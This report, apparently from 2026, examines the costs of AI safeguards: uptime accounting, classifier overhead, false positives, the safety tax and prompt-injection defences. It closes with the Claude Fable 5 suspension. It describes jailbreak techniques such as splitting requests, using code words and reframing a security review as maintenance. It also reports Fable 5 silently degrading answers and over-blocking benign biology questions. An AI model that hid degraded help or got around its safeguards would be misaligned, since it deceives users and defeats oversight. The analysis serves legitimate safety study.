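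Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 from June 12 to July 1 had little or no effect on its recorded uptime. Anthropic reported higher uptime for the 90 days to August 26, which include the whole suspension (Anthropic, 2026), than it had reported just before the suspension began (Anthropic, 2026). If Fable 5 had made up only a tenth of the API's service and Anthropic had counted the 19 days as downtime for that tenth, uptime could not have exceeded 98%. Anthropic did post the suspension on its status page, and IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) shows it labeled "Minor". A developer judged on this kind of figure could withdraw a dangerous model without missing its uptime target, although it would still lose revenue and annoy customers.

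Refunds probably put less pressure on these companies than the risk of losing customers does. A customer who pays Google $20,000 a month and gets 99.2% uptime can claim $2,000, but if that customer moves to a competitor, Google loses the full $20,000 a month. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) put the Claude API's uptime at about 99.05% over the 90 days to late April, called this substandard for business use, and suggested that reliability may become critical in choosing a supplier.

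### Which failures count?

A wrongly refused request usually doesn't count as a failure. Refusals from Anthropic's classifiers return a success code, and Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* adds that the system records refused requests in a batch as successes. A refusal from the model itself is ordinary text. Google's contract counts only error codes beginning with 5, which signal server faults. A reply in *FinishReason*, a thread on Google's developer forum, says that a blocked Gemini request also returns a success code. A filter could therefore block every harmless chemistry question for a month without Google owing a refund under its uptime promise.

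Fallback is harder still to track. Once a classifier has sent a conversation to a weaker Claude model, Anthropic may send later messages straight to that model for about an hour. Suppose the second of 20 user messages in a conversation triggers the classifier. A customer who counts refusals would find a rate of 5%, but the weaker model would have written 19 of the 20 answers. The customer would have to check which model produced each answer to notice this.

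However, an overloaded or broken safeguard can cause downtime. On February 27, 2026, a faulty configuration change to a safety filtering service disrupted all Gemini models on Google's business platform for nearly two hours, according to a Google report included in Pingoru's *Vertex AI Gemini API customers experienced increased error rates* (2026). Google's automatic monitoring raised an alert after 17 minutes, and engineers restored the earlier configuration. Customers with reserved capacity received error code 503. Pay-as-you-go customers mostly received error code 429 (too many requests), which would not count as downtime under the current contract. Even if every minute of the disruption had counted, February uptime would have been 99.7%, above the promised 99.5%.

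When a filter breaks, a company can let requests through unchecked or stop answering them. An uptime target encourages letting them through, because unchecked answers count as successes. Google's customers received errors, so its system evidently did not just skip the filter. OpenAI advises customers who build AI agents to "fail closed", which means blocking actions when the system that reviews them is unavailable.

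After the outage, Google added mandatory checks to its release process. These should prevent similar faults, but they could also delay an urgent filter unless engineers have a faster way to release it.

Uptime targets affect AI safeguards differently from ordinary patches. They make a team wary of a filter that might crash the service, but not of one that refuses too many requests. A team judged only on uptime may therefore be slow to install a new filter, and then slow to narrow it if it refuses too many.

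### Safeguards and scarce computing power

Classifiers and monitors use computing power that could otherwise answer users' requests. Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 950 at its busiest. Adding a safeguard that increases the computing needed for each request by 8% cuts capacity to about 926, so 24 requests a second fail at the peak. If the peak lasts two hours a day, at least 0.2% of the day's requests fail, twice what a 99.9% target allows. This would not count as downtime under Google's contract, because only 2.5% of requests fail even at the peak. The company can add machines, turn some customers away, miss its target or run the safeguard on fewer requests.

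Developers cannot always add machines at short notice. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to protect capacity for existing subscribers using GPT-6 Astra. The pause shows that computing power, which OpenAI also needed to monitor Astra, was scarce. It does not show that OpenAI weakened a safeguard to save capacity or that its safeguards caused the shortage.

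Promises about speed can create a similar conflict, because a safety check can make an answer take longer, as OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* warns. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* says that some large customers may receive credits if the company misses its speed targets for GPT-5.6 and earlier models, but that faster service for Astra carries no such guarantee. The effect of a check also depends on how the company measures speed. Under its guarantee for customers who reserve capacity, Google times an answer from its first visible word to its last, so a safety check that delays the start of the answer would not affect the measured speed, but one that slows the answer as it appears would.

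### Counting what uptime leaves out

An AI company could count wrongly blocked requests as failures. It cannot tell automatically which blocks were mistakes, but it can have people review a sample. Suppose a classifier blocks 10,000 of a million requests in four weeks, and reviewers find that 400 of 500 randomly chosen blocked requests were harmless. The company would estimate that 8,000 requests were wrongly blocked. Some business customers do not let AI companies store their requests, so the sample would have to leave those requests out.

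Counting those 8,000 false positives against the ordinary error budget would be a mistake. A 99.9% target allows only 1,000 failures, so the team would have to freeze its releases or weaken the classifier, even if the developer had deliberately accepted the false positives as a safety margin. A separate limit for false positives would work better. If the company set it at 10,000 and the estimate rose above that, engineers would have to make the classifier more precise before adding features. Thurgood's policy is a precedent, since it requires the team to work on reliability if the service met its target only by miscategorising errors.

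The company also needs a measure of danger to weigh against these two. It could set a quarterly limit of, say, 72 hours on the total time that serious jailbreaks remain unfixed after someone reports them. If one took 50 hours to fix, 22 hours would remain for the rest of the quarter. Exceeding the limit would halt new features, just as exceeding an error budget does. A team could cheat by searching less for jailbreaks or by rating serious ones as minor, so people outside the team should do the searching and rating.

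Extra measures will achieve little if managers' careers depend on other numbers, such as the target OpenAI set for ChatGPT's daily users. Microsoft tried to fix this problem after the Cyber Safety Review Board called its security culture inadequate. In May 2024 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority. From that July, the company based one third of the individual-performance portion of senior executives' bonuses on cybersecurity. It also made security part of every employee's performance review.

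The sums at stake could be small compared with the rest of an executive's pay. For the year to June 2024, Nadella asked for a smaller cash bonus because of the security failures and received $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. But his total pay rose to $79.1 million. There seems to be no published evidence on whether the new bonuses made Microsoft fix weaknesses faster.

An AI company that copied the idea would have to choose carefully what to reward. Catastrophic misuse is so rare that a careless company could go years without any, so a bonus for avoiding it would mostly reward luck. Bonuses for fixing reported jailbreaks quickly would depend more on what managers do, but would also encourage crude filters unless the same managers lost money when false positives rose.

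## How much do AI safeguards cost in usability, computing power and ability?

Uptime figures don't capture most of what users lose to a safeguard, but developers and researchers have measured some of these losses directly. The fullest record is for Constitutional Classifiers, the filters Anthropic uses to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Between January 2025 and January 2026, the extra computing power they needed fell from 23.7% to about 1%. Other safeguards still have substantial drawbacks, and the published figures leave out some of the effects that matter most to users.

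### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a list of what the model may and may not help with. For example, the model may explain high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model writes example conversations based on these rules, and Anthropic trains its classifiers on them. In the 2025 design, one classifier checked the user's request and another checked the answer as the model wrote it, so the second classifier could stop the answer partway through.

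In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a prototype safeguard by offering outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten questions about weapons. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours in total, and none of their techniques got all ten answers in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, far too much for a commercial product.

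The figure of 23.7% comes from a later version, which covered only chemical weapons and used smaller models as classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, this version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the increase was not statistically significant. In tests with computer-generated attacks, the later version cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. When the researchers applied the improved methods to the prototype's wider list of dangers, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%. The low figures of 23.7% and 0.38 points therefore come from a different system than the one that withstood 3,000 hours of human attack.

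In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a system that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got answers to all eight questions, and one of them used a universal jailbreak.

Attackers had found they could split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces or have the model answer in code words. If the model calls dangerous ingredients "food flavorings", a classifier that reads only the answer may mistake it for a food recipe. Anthropic responded with a single classifier that reads the request and answer together. It was harder to evade but needed 50% more computing power than the two classifiers it replaced.

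### Why a cheap first check saves so much

Suppose a full classifier costs 1 cent per request, or $10 per 1,000 requests. A smaller classifier at a third of the price could check every request and pass only the most suspicious 10% to the full one. The total would then be $4.33 per 1,000 requests: $3.33 for the small classifier and $1 for the full one. To save much more, the company has to make the small classifier cheaper, because it checks every request.

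Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, built a two-stage system with about these proportions, then replaced the small classifier with a probe. A language model computes thousands of internal numbers for each token, or piece of a word. The probe multiplies those numbers by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score. Because the model has already computed the numbers, the probe adds almost no computation. For one mid-sized open model, the researchers estimated that it takes about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with 8 billion for running even a small separate model. Their probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier, which would reduce the bill in the example to about 55 cents.

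The probe can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because a flagged exchange goes to the full classifier and the user sees nothing unless the system then refuses. Misses are more serious because the full classifier never checks exchanges that the probe lets through. For flagged exchanges, the system gives the probe's and classifier's scores nearly equal weight. Combining them works better than using either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

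The table compares the four versions that Cunningham and colleagues tested.

| Version | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Live queries refused | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and answer | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One check on both together | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two stages, small classifier first | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Two stages, probe first | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

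The saving came partly from a more efficient full classifier, which cut the computing power needed to check everything from 150 to about 50. Running it on only 5.5% of traffic reduces the figure to about 2.8, close to the 3.5 in the table. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the final overhead at roughly 1% of the computing power needed to run Claude Opus 4. Opus 4 takes more computing power to run than the model in the 2025 test, so the same classifier would add a larger percentage to a model that takes less.

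The fall in refusals is less clear. Anthropic compares the final 0.05% with the original 0.38% and calls it an 87% drop, but most of that drop cannot be due to the two-stage design. The researchers' own rebuilt version of the 2025 design refused only 0.073%, and adding the probe raised refusals slightly. The units may differ too. The 2025 figure counts conversations, while the 2026 one counts queries. If a conversation contained eight queries, refusing 0.05% of queries could interrupt up to 0.4% of conversations. (The 0.05% also includes any refusals that were correct, so the rate of false positives is a little lower.)

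For the final version, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000 and challenged attackers to get the model to answer eight questions. The researchers counted a technique as a serious weakness if it got more than five of the questions answered in at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, attackers found one such weakness, and no technique got all eight answered.

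Finding only one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts doesn't show that the final version is the strongest. If it were as weak as the rebuilt 2025 design, that many attempts would find 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. If it were as weak as the two-stage system without the probe, that chance would be about 48%. Experts outside the reward programme also found universal jailbreaks for that earlier two-stage system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The results suggest that the safeguard now needs much less computing power and is no weaker, but not that it became stronger.

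### Why nearly all the flags are wrong

Suppose ten of a million requests are harmful, and a classifier catches all ten but also flags 0.05% of the harmless ones. It blocks about 500 harmless requests, so 98% of its flags are wrong. Because it already catches every harmful request, it can improve only by flagging fewer harmless ones, and its false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.001% for half its flags to be right. At a rate of 0.38%, it would block 3,800 harmless requests, and at the prototype's 44% it would block 440,000.

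Such a classifier can still be worth running. If each wrongly blocked request costs $2, as in the earlier example, the 500 false positives cost $1,000. The classifier is worth that cost if the ten harmful requests would otherwise do more than $100 of damage each on average.

But if each flag came from a different account, closing every flagged account would punish 50 innocent people for each guilty one. Closing accounts only after repeated flags is much fairer if false positives are random, because someone who sends 100 harmless requests has about a 5% chance of at least one flag but only about a 1 in 50,000 chance of three or more.

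False positives are more common on some topics, though, so a chemist may get them repeatedly. Sharma and colleagues tested their chemical-weapons classifiers on 1,000 conversations about chemistry. The model refused 3.6% of them, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the share they added in general traffic. The false-positive rate was 26% on a set of very hard chemistry questions and 1.5% on easier exam questions.

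Cunningham and colleagues give no separate rate for chemists or biologists using the 2026 system, but they say the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often. The average could be low even if the system blocked a small group's requests much more often. If chemists sent 1% of all requests and the system blocked 4% of theirs, they would account for 0.04 of the 0.05 percentage points in the average. The system would block only about one in 10,000 requests from everyone else.

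A company can also have a low rate for one model and not keep it for the next, as happened when Fable 5 launched.

### What OpenAI's 20% pays for

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a much higher figure for a different kind of safeguard. It estimates that monitoring takes "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", meaning the computing power used to run models rather than train them. OpenAI had recently expanded this monitoring because of a security incident and its models' growing hacking skills.

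The system monitors models for unauthorised actions, such as breaking into other computers, stealing data or disabling safeguards. Detectors that use little computing power check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. These use much more computing power to examine the model's actions, its visible reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, it expects them to pause the work unless they confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

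OpenAI's reported overhead is twenty times Anthropic's, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the safeguards do different work. Anthropic's classifiers look for a few kinds of dangerous information in conversations with users. OpenAI's investigators may have to follow a long task through many actions to determine whether the model exceeded its instructions. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports a spokesperson saying that the figure reflects internal research, so it may be a poor guide to the overhead of serving customers.

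The 20% also applies only to the work that OpenAI monitors. If that were half of the company's inference, monitoring would add 10% to the total. OpenAI says the cost varies substantially between kinds of training and testing but has not published the range. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reported that the company would not pass the cost directly to customers.

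OpenAI already uses detectors that need little computing power to choose which tasks to investigate, so it cannot repeat Anthropic's saving by adding a first stage. It could still use less computing power per investigation or investigate fewer tasks. Suppose the detectors use no computing power and investigating a task takes twice as much as the task itself. An overhead of 20% would then mean that the investigators examine a tenth of all tasks, and halving that share would halve the overhead. Investigating fewer tasks would be safe only if the detectors still caught the dangerous ones.

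### Does safety training make models worse at reasoning?

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can weaken it at unrelated tasks, a loss that researchers call a safety tax or alignment tax. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in s1.1-32B, an open model that reasons step by step before it answers. They trained the model further on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses, making five passes through the set. They compared training on DirectRefusal, whose examples contain a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal, with training on SafeChain, whose examples contain long reasoning.

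| Stage of training | Average score on three reasoning tests | Harmful questions that got harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After adding DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After adding SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Ten minutes of training on DirectRefusal left the model worse at these tests than it had been before it was trained to reason. On one of the three tests, its score fell from 40% to 13%, but that test has only 30 problems, so the drop amounts to eight correct answers. Its score on a set of 500 mathematics problems also fell, from 92% to 49%, which is far too large a drop to be due to chance.

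SafeChain reduced the model's ability less, but it also gave less protection against harmful answers. When it was applied to LIMO-32B, another open reasoning model, the score on a graduate-level science test fell by eight percentage points and the rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

A careful developer's model would probably lose less ability than the experiment suggests. The researchers trained the model only on harmful questions, with no ordinary problems mixed in to preserve its other skills. A model trained on a thousand examples of brief reasoning followed by refusal may learn to reason briefly about everything.

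Later results support this explanation. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, found an even larger loss in a smaller model, whose average score fell from 57.8% to 18.5% after training on DirectRefusal. They then had the model rewrite the training examples in its own words. With the rewritten examples its score fell only to 48.7%, and its rate of safe answers was 96.3% instead of 99.5%. (The lead researcher on the 2025 study also worked on this one, so it is not an independent confirmation.)

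Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, trained models on their own answers instead of fixed examples. As the model writes an answer, a frozen copy of it, with added safety instructions, rates every possible next token at each step. Training then moves the model's ratings towards the copy's. The two differ mostly in the first few words, which determine whether the model helps or refuses, so the training changes little else. The average reasoning score of Qwen3-8B, one of five models in the study, rose from 84.0% to 86.6%. Another 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 73.0% to 71.8%, and the smallest model's fell from 51.7% to 48.0%.

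Qwen3-8B's average gain came entirely from two programming tests, while its scores on two mathematics tests and one science test fell slightly. The reasoning scores also don't measure refusals of harmless requests. In one test of such requests, Qwen3-8B refused 11.3% after the training, up from 0.5%, and Qwen3-1.7B refused 20.8%, up from zero.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the tax exactly. If J is the model's average reasoning score, θ₀ its weights before safety training and θ its weights afterwards, the tax is

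max(0, J(θ₀) − J(θ))

Each step of training nudges the weights in some direction. The researchers calculate one direction that improves safety, s, and another that improves reasoning, r. If the two conflict, meaning that their dot product s·r is negative, they remove the conflicting part of the safety step:

new s = s − (s·r / |r|²) r

Suppose a model had only two weights, with r = (1, 0) and s = (−3, 4). The safety step s would undo some of the reasoning because its first number is negative. The formula changes s to (0, 4), which leaves reasoning alone but shortens the safety step from 5 to 4. The method also favours reasoning problems that conflict least with the safety step, so that less of the step is lost.

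Sun and colleagues report that their method eliminates the tax in models with between 1.5 billion and 671 billion parameters. The mathematical guarantee is approximate and covers only small steps and the kinds of reasoning in the training data, so skills missing from that data could still decline.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that earlier remedies still left a slight loss. Researchers at Anthropic have since automated the search for better remedies. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems devise training methods to address ten problems, including deception and flattery. Anthropic wrote that Claude found fixes for all ten "without degrading capabilities", though Chen and colleagues described the aim more cautiously as "largely preserving general capability".

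Safety training can also start earlier. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested adding synthetic documents to the text a model first learns from, and found only a marginal effect on general ability. The paper argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety method if it reduces ability only slightly and fits easily into their existing training.

### Protecting agents from planted instructions

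In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent may read, such as a line telling it to forward the user's bank statements. Filters and training can make the attack less likely to succeed, but some researchers have redesigned the agent so that planted text has much less influence on its actions.

The best-known design is CaMeL, which researchers from Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025. Suppose a user asks an agent to read the latest invoice and email the total to their accountant. One model receives only the user's request and writes the steps as a short program. A separate model reads the invoice and extracts the total but cannot use tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks forbidden uses. An instruction planted in the invoice might produce a wrong total but cannot add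 a step that sends the user's files to a stranger.

This protection makes the agent less flexible because it must plan its steps before reading anything untrusted. That makes it difficult for the agent to handle a request like "do whatever my manager's email asks". The CaMeL paper reports that agents completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test, with the protection and 84% without it.

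Weaker models seem to lose much more. In *AutoDojo* (2026), which used three of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks, the small model GPT-4o-mini completed 66.7% of tasks without protection and 26.3% with CaMeL. CaMeL also cut the share of standard attacks that succeeded against the model from 58.6% to zero. The newer GPT-5.4-mini completed 52.6% of tasks with CaMeL. Better models may therefore reduce this loss even if the protection does not change.

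Lighter defences can appear to improve an agent's performance. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested GPT-4o on tasks that contained attacks. With no defence, the agent completed 60.9% of the tasks. Repeating the user's request to the agent raised this to 69.9%, and marking outside text as untrusted raised it to 66.2%. A detector that looked for planted instructions lowered it to 32.0%. A defence can raise the score because a successful attack often distracts the agent from its real task. These results therefore provide little evidence of how the defences affect users whose agents never meet an attack.

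A defence's test score can also include failures the defence did not cause. In one AgentDojo task, the agent has to pay a bill, but the planted text replaces the bill's contents, so even a perfectly protected agent cannot find out what to pay.

Training models to resist attacks has had mixed effects on their ability. *PromptArmor* (2025) reports that training-based defences such as SecAlign did poorly on AgentDojo even without attacks, largely because the models had become worse at following instructions, and left them out of its comparison for that reason. But *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) found that after further training, a small Llama model completed 31.8% of the easiest tasks under attack, up from 24.9%, and the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 4.2% to 0.9%. A second round of training stopped every attack in the test but lowered completion to 28.2%.

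A developer can also switch off the features that attackers would use. An agent that cannot send email cannot leak files that way, whatever instructions it reads. How much ability the agent loses depends on how many tasks need the feature. If an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks and 25 of those 80 require sending email, switching email off reduces the number it completes to 55.

### What better engineering can and cannot reduce

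Computing overhead has fallen fastest because engineers can reuse work the model has already done and run the checks that need more computing power only on suspicious cases. Losses from safety training also seem largely avoidable, at least in open models. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally produced fewer false positives on chemistry questions while stopping the same share of attacks.

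Some false positives will remain however good the classifier is. A toxicology student and a poisoner can type the same question, and a system that receives only the text has to treat them alike. The developer can ask who the user is and why they want to know, but that takes time, intrudes on privacy and fails if the user lies.

Even a very low false-positive rate can interrupt many long tasks. Suppose a safeguard checks every step of an agent's work, wrongly stops 0.05% of harmless steps, and makes its mistakes at random. It would interrupt about 2.5% of 50-step tasks and 22% of 500-step tasks. As agents take on longer tasks, developers will have to lower the rate per step to keep the share of interrupted tasks from rising.

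Companies rarely publish how much a safeguard hinders the people it affects most, or how many of them stop asking the model for help. Outsiders also cannot measure how much ability a leading model lost in safety training, because companies normally release only the finished version. A company could test the model before and after safety training on the same harmless tasks and publish the results by profession, without revealing how to get past its safeguards.

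## What happened when a jailbreak report took Claude Fable 5 offline?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and withdrew it three days later, after a report of a jailbreak led the US government to restrict access. The model came back on July 1 with an extra classifier that blocked harmless coding requests more often. By September, Anthropic had removed many of its launch restrictions. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, because few outsiders have read the jailbreak report and, according to the company, the government's letter did not explain its concern.

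### A launch with a wide safety margin

Until June, Anthropic had given models as capable as Fable 5 only to selected organisations. Its Project Glasswing, which began in April, let companies that maintain important software use such a model to find flaws before attackers did. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out on the same day and share the same underlying model. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, with its safeguards against hacking lifted, and everyone else got Fable 5, with those safeguards on.

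Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers have to separate four kinds of request, which Anthropic set out in July.

| Kind of request | Example | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a network, as professionals do with the owner's permission | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other available models can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
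| Benign | Debugging, or repairing a known flaw | Allow |

The classifier has a margin because an attacker can describe a break-in as a routine check, and blocking only obviously risky requests would miss a well-disguised attack. Anthropic made Fable 5's margin much wider than any earlier model's, so it also blocked more requests from people who really were doing routine checks.

In biology it blocked almost everything. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, which reports test results, concluded that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Dangerous and useful biology are also hard to tell apart. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the germ it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

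At launch, Anthropic gave a trigger rate of less than 5% of sessions. That figure includes correct blocks, so it is not a false-positive rate, although a practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief treated it as one. The practitioner's team had seen legitimate security prompts trigger the safeguards significantly more often. CSO reported that Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, had a similar experience when his routine work on responding to break-ins was sent to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Neither article gave counts.

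*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside test with no named author, measured how often Fable 5's safeguards block harmless questions. The tester took the first 15 multiple-choice questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a standard collection of academic exam questions, and sent each one separately to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 answered all 120, while Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43, or 36%.

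| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 in each |

The results for single subjects are more useful than the total of 36%, which is a poor guide to everyday use because the tester deliberately chose five of the eight subjects for being close to topics the classifiers guard. All 15 high-school biology questions were blocked, including one about natural selection in giraffes. If the safeguards blocked only 80% of such questions, there would have been about a 4% chance of that result. All 15 computer security questions got through, but this is weaker evidence, since a classifier that blocked one such question in ten would still let all 15 through about a fifth of the time. Exam questions about security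 also differ from the practical work that Lee was doing.

Anthropic had said that blocked questions would switch to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. When the tester used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a blocked question returned an error instead. Some users may therefore have lost the service altogether in these cases.

### Would waiting have been better?

Anthropic could have held Fable 5 back until it had more precise classifiers, a delay it estimated at weeks or months. The improved biology classifier arrived about eight weeks after launch.

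Launching with broad blocks leaves biologists little worse off than delaying the launch would. If Fable 5 sends their question to Opus 4.8, they get an answer from the model they would have been using anyway, while programmers and lawyers get the better model two months sooner. The complaints about blocked biology questions are therefore a reason to build a better classifier quickly, but hardly a reason to delay the launch.

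The early launch adds risk because it gives attackers eight more weeks to look for a way past the classifiers. Anthropic had some evidence that this would be difficult, since an outside programme that paid for jailbreaks had found no universal one in more than 1,000 hours of testing. However, the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test, and Anthropic said that preventing them completely was probably impossible.

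Anthropic also had a commercial reason not to delay the launch. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, noted that the launch came just over a week after Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public. This motive does not make the decision wrong, but Anthropic would receive the revenue from an early launch while people outside the company bore much of the risk.

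### The safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 notifies users when a hacking or biology request goes to a weaker model. At launch, another safeguard operated without notifying them. If a classifier detected work on building frontier language models, such as designing the systems that train them, Fable 5 would still answer, but less well than it could. The original system card, quoted in Willison (2026), described methods that included altering the prompt, shifting the model's internal activity while it worked, and making small adjustments to its weights. Anthropic expected this safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

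Anthropic was worried about speeding up rivals who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards, though it said it was unsure how severe the risk was. Willison believed it was the first time the company had announced a silent intervention of this kind.

Researchers found the passage within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the covert loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the same research it was hindering elsewhere. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* (2026) reported that people feared they had paid for a model that wasn't doing what they expected.

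By June 10 Anthropic had backed down. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman. The company kept the restriction but made it visible, with flagged requests falling back to an Opus model. It warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers. A likely reason for the increase is that people can reword their requests once they see what triggers a block, so a visible safeguard has to block a wider range of requests.

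The case for hiding a safeguard rests on that same point, because each visible block gives an attacker a little information about where the boundary lies. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and thinks Fable 5 blocks far too much, wrote in the company's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that the presence or absence of a denial from the model's biology filter probably leaks information.

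But hiding a safeguard makes each false positive much worse. An engineer who knows that a weaker model wrote the answer can check it, rephrase the question or use another service. Otherwise, the engineer might spend a week building on a deliberately poor design. Anthropic would also find it harder to learn which harmless requests the classifier was catching, because people can't report blocks they don't notice.

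The 0.03% figure also leaves out the effect on everyone else. Anyone who got a bad answer about machine learning had to wonder whether the model had made a mistake or the safeguard had weakened the answer. Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, commits Claude to help as well as it can or make clear that it isn't doing so. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that the safeguard plausibly broke this commitment.

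Anthropic had used visible blocks for hacking and biological weapons, where it was more confident of the danger and attackers had just as much reason to probe. That makes it hard to justify hiding a restriction meant for a risk it was less sure about. The restriction also hindered Anthropic's competitors, which gave outsiders a particular reason to want to know when it applied.

### The order of June 12

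During that dispute, researchers at Amazon tested whether they could get past Fable 5's hacking safeguards. Anthropic showed their report to Moussouris, who describes the test in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but helped when they presented the job as ordinary maintenance. After several manual steps, they had scripts for testing the repairs.

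The report quickly reached the White House. According to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy met officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The officials decided to restrict the models, and President Trump soon approved the decision. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei argued in several calls that the bypass was narrow.

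The order arrived at 5:21 on Friday afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It cited national security and barred foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. A source familiar with the company told Fortune that Anthropic had 90 minutes to pull Fable 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including the Glasswing partners who were using Mythos 5 to repair software.

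Anthropic complied but objected. It said that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, companies would have to stop releasing new models. It also thought the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

### Was it a jailbreak?

The researchers got past a safeguard in the sense that Fable 5 did something it had refused to do when asked more directly. Anthropic accepted this but called the case borderline, because the technique had reached only into the safety margin. Moussouris says it wasn't a bypass at all, because defenders find, fix and test flaws every day. She thinks removing the ability would make the model worse at repairing software.

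The two sides also described the output differently. Moussouris describes scripts that test patches, while Anthropic says that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Both descriptions could fit the same file, because a good way to test a patch is to attempt the attack it should stop.

Anthropic's main argument was that the technique gave attackers nothing new. It found that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the flaws described in the report. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. If that is right, anyone who wanted this help could already get it elsewhere, and withdrawing Fable 5 protected almost nobody.

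Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to its strongest models, but the comparison it describes covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. Those flaws were simple, so it is not surprising that weaker models could find them. Fable 5 was dangerous because it could find flaws that other models miss, and officials had to judge whether the same technique would work on those. A test on harder flaws would have been much better evidence.

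An official who did not know the answer could reasonably have preferred caution, since an attack, unlike a suspension, cannot be undone. The form of the order is harder to defend. Anthropic was already sending nearly all biology questions to a weaker model, and it could probably have done the same with requests to review or repair code while everyone studied the report. That would have angered programmers but left the model available to all its other users.

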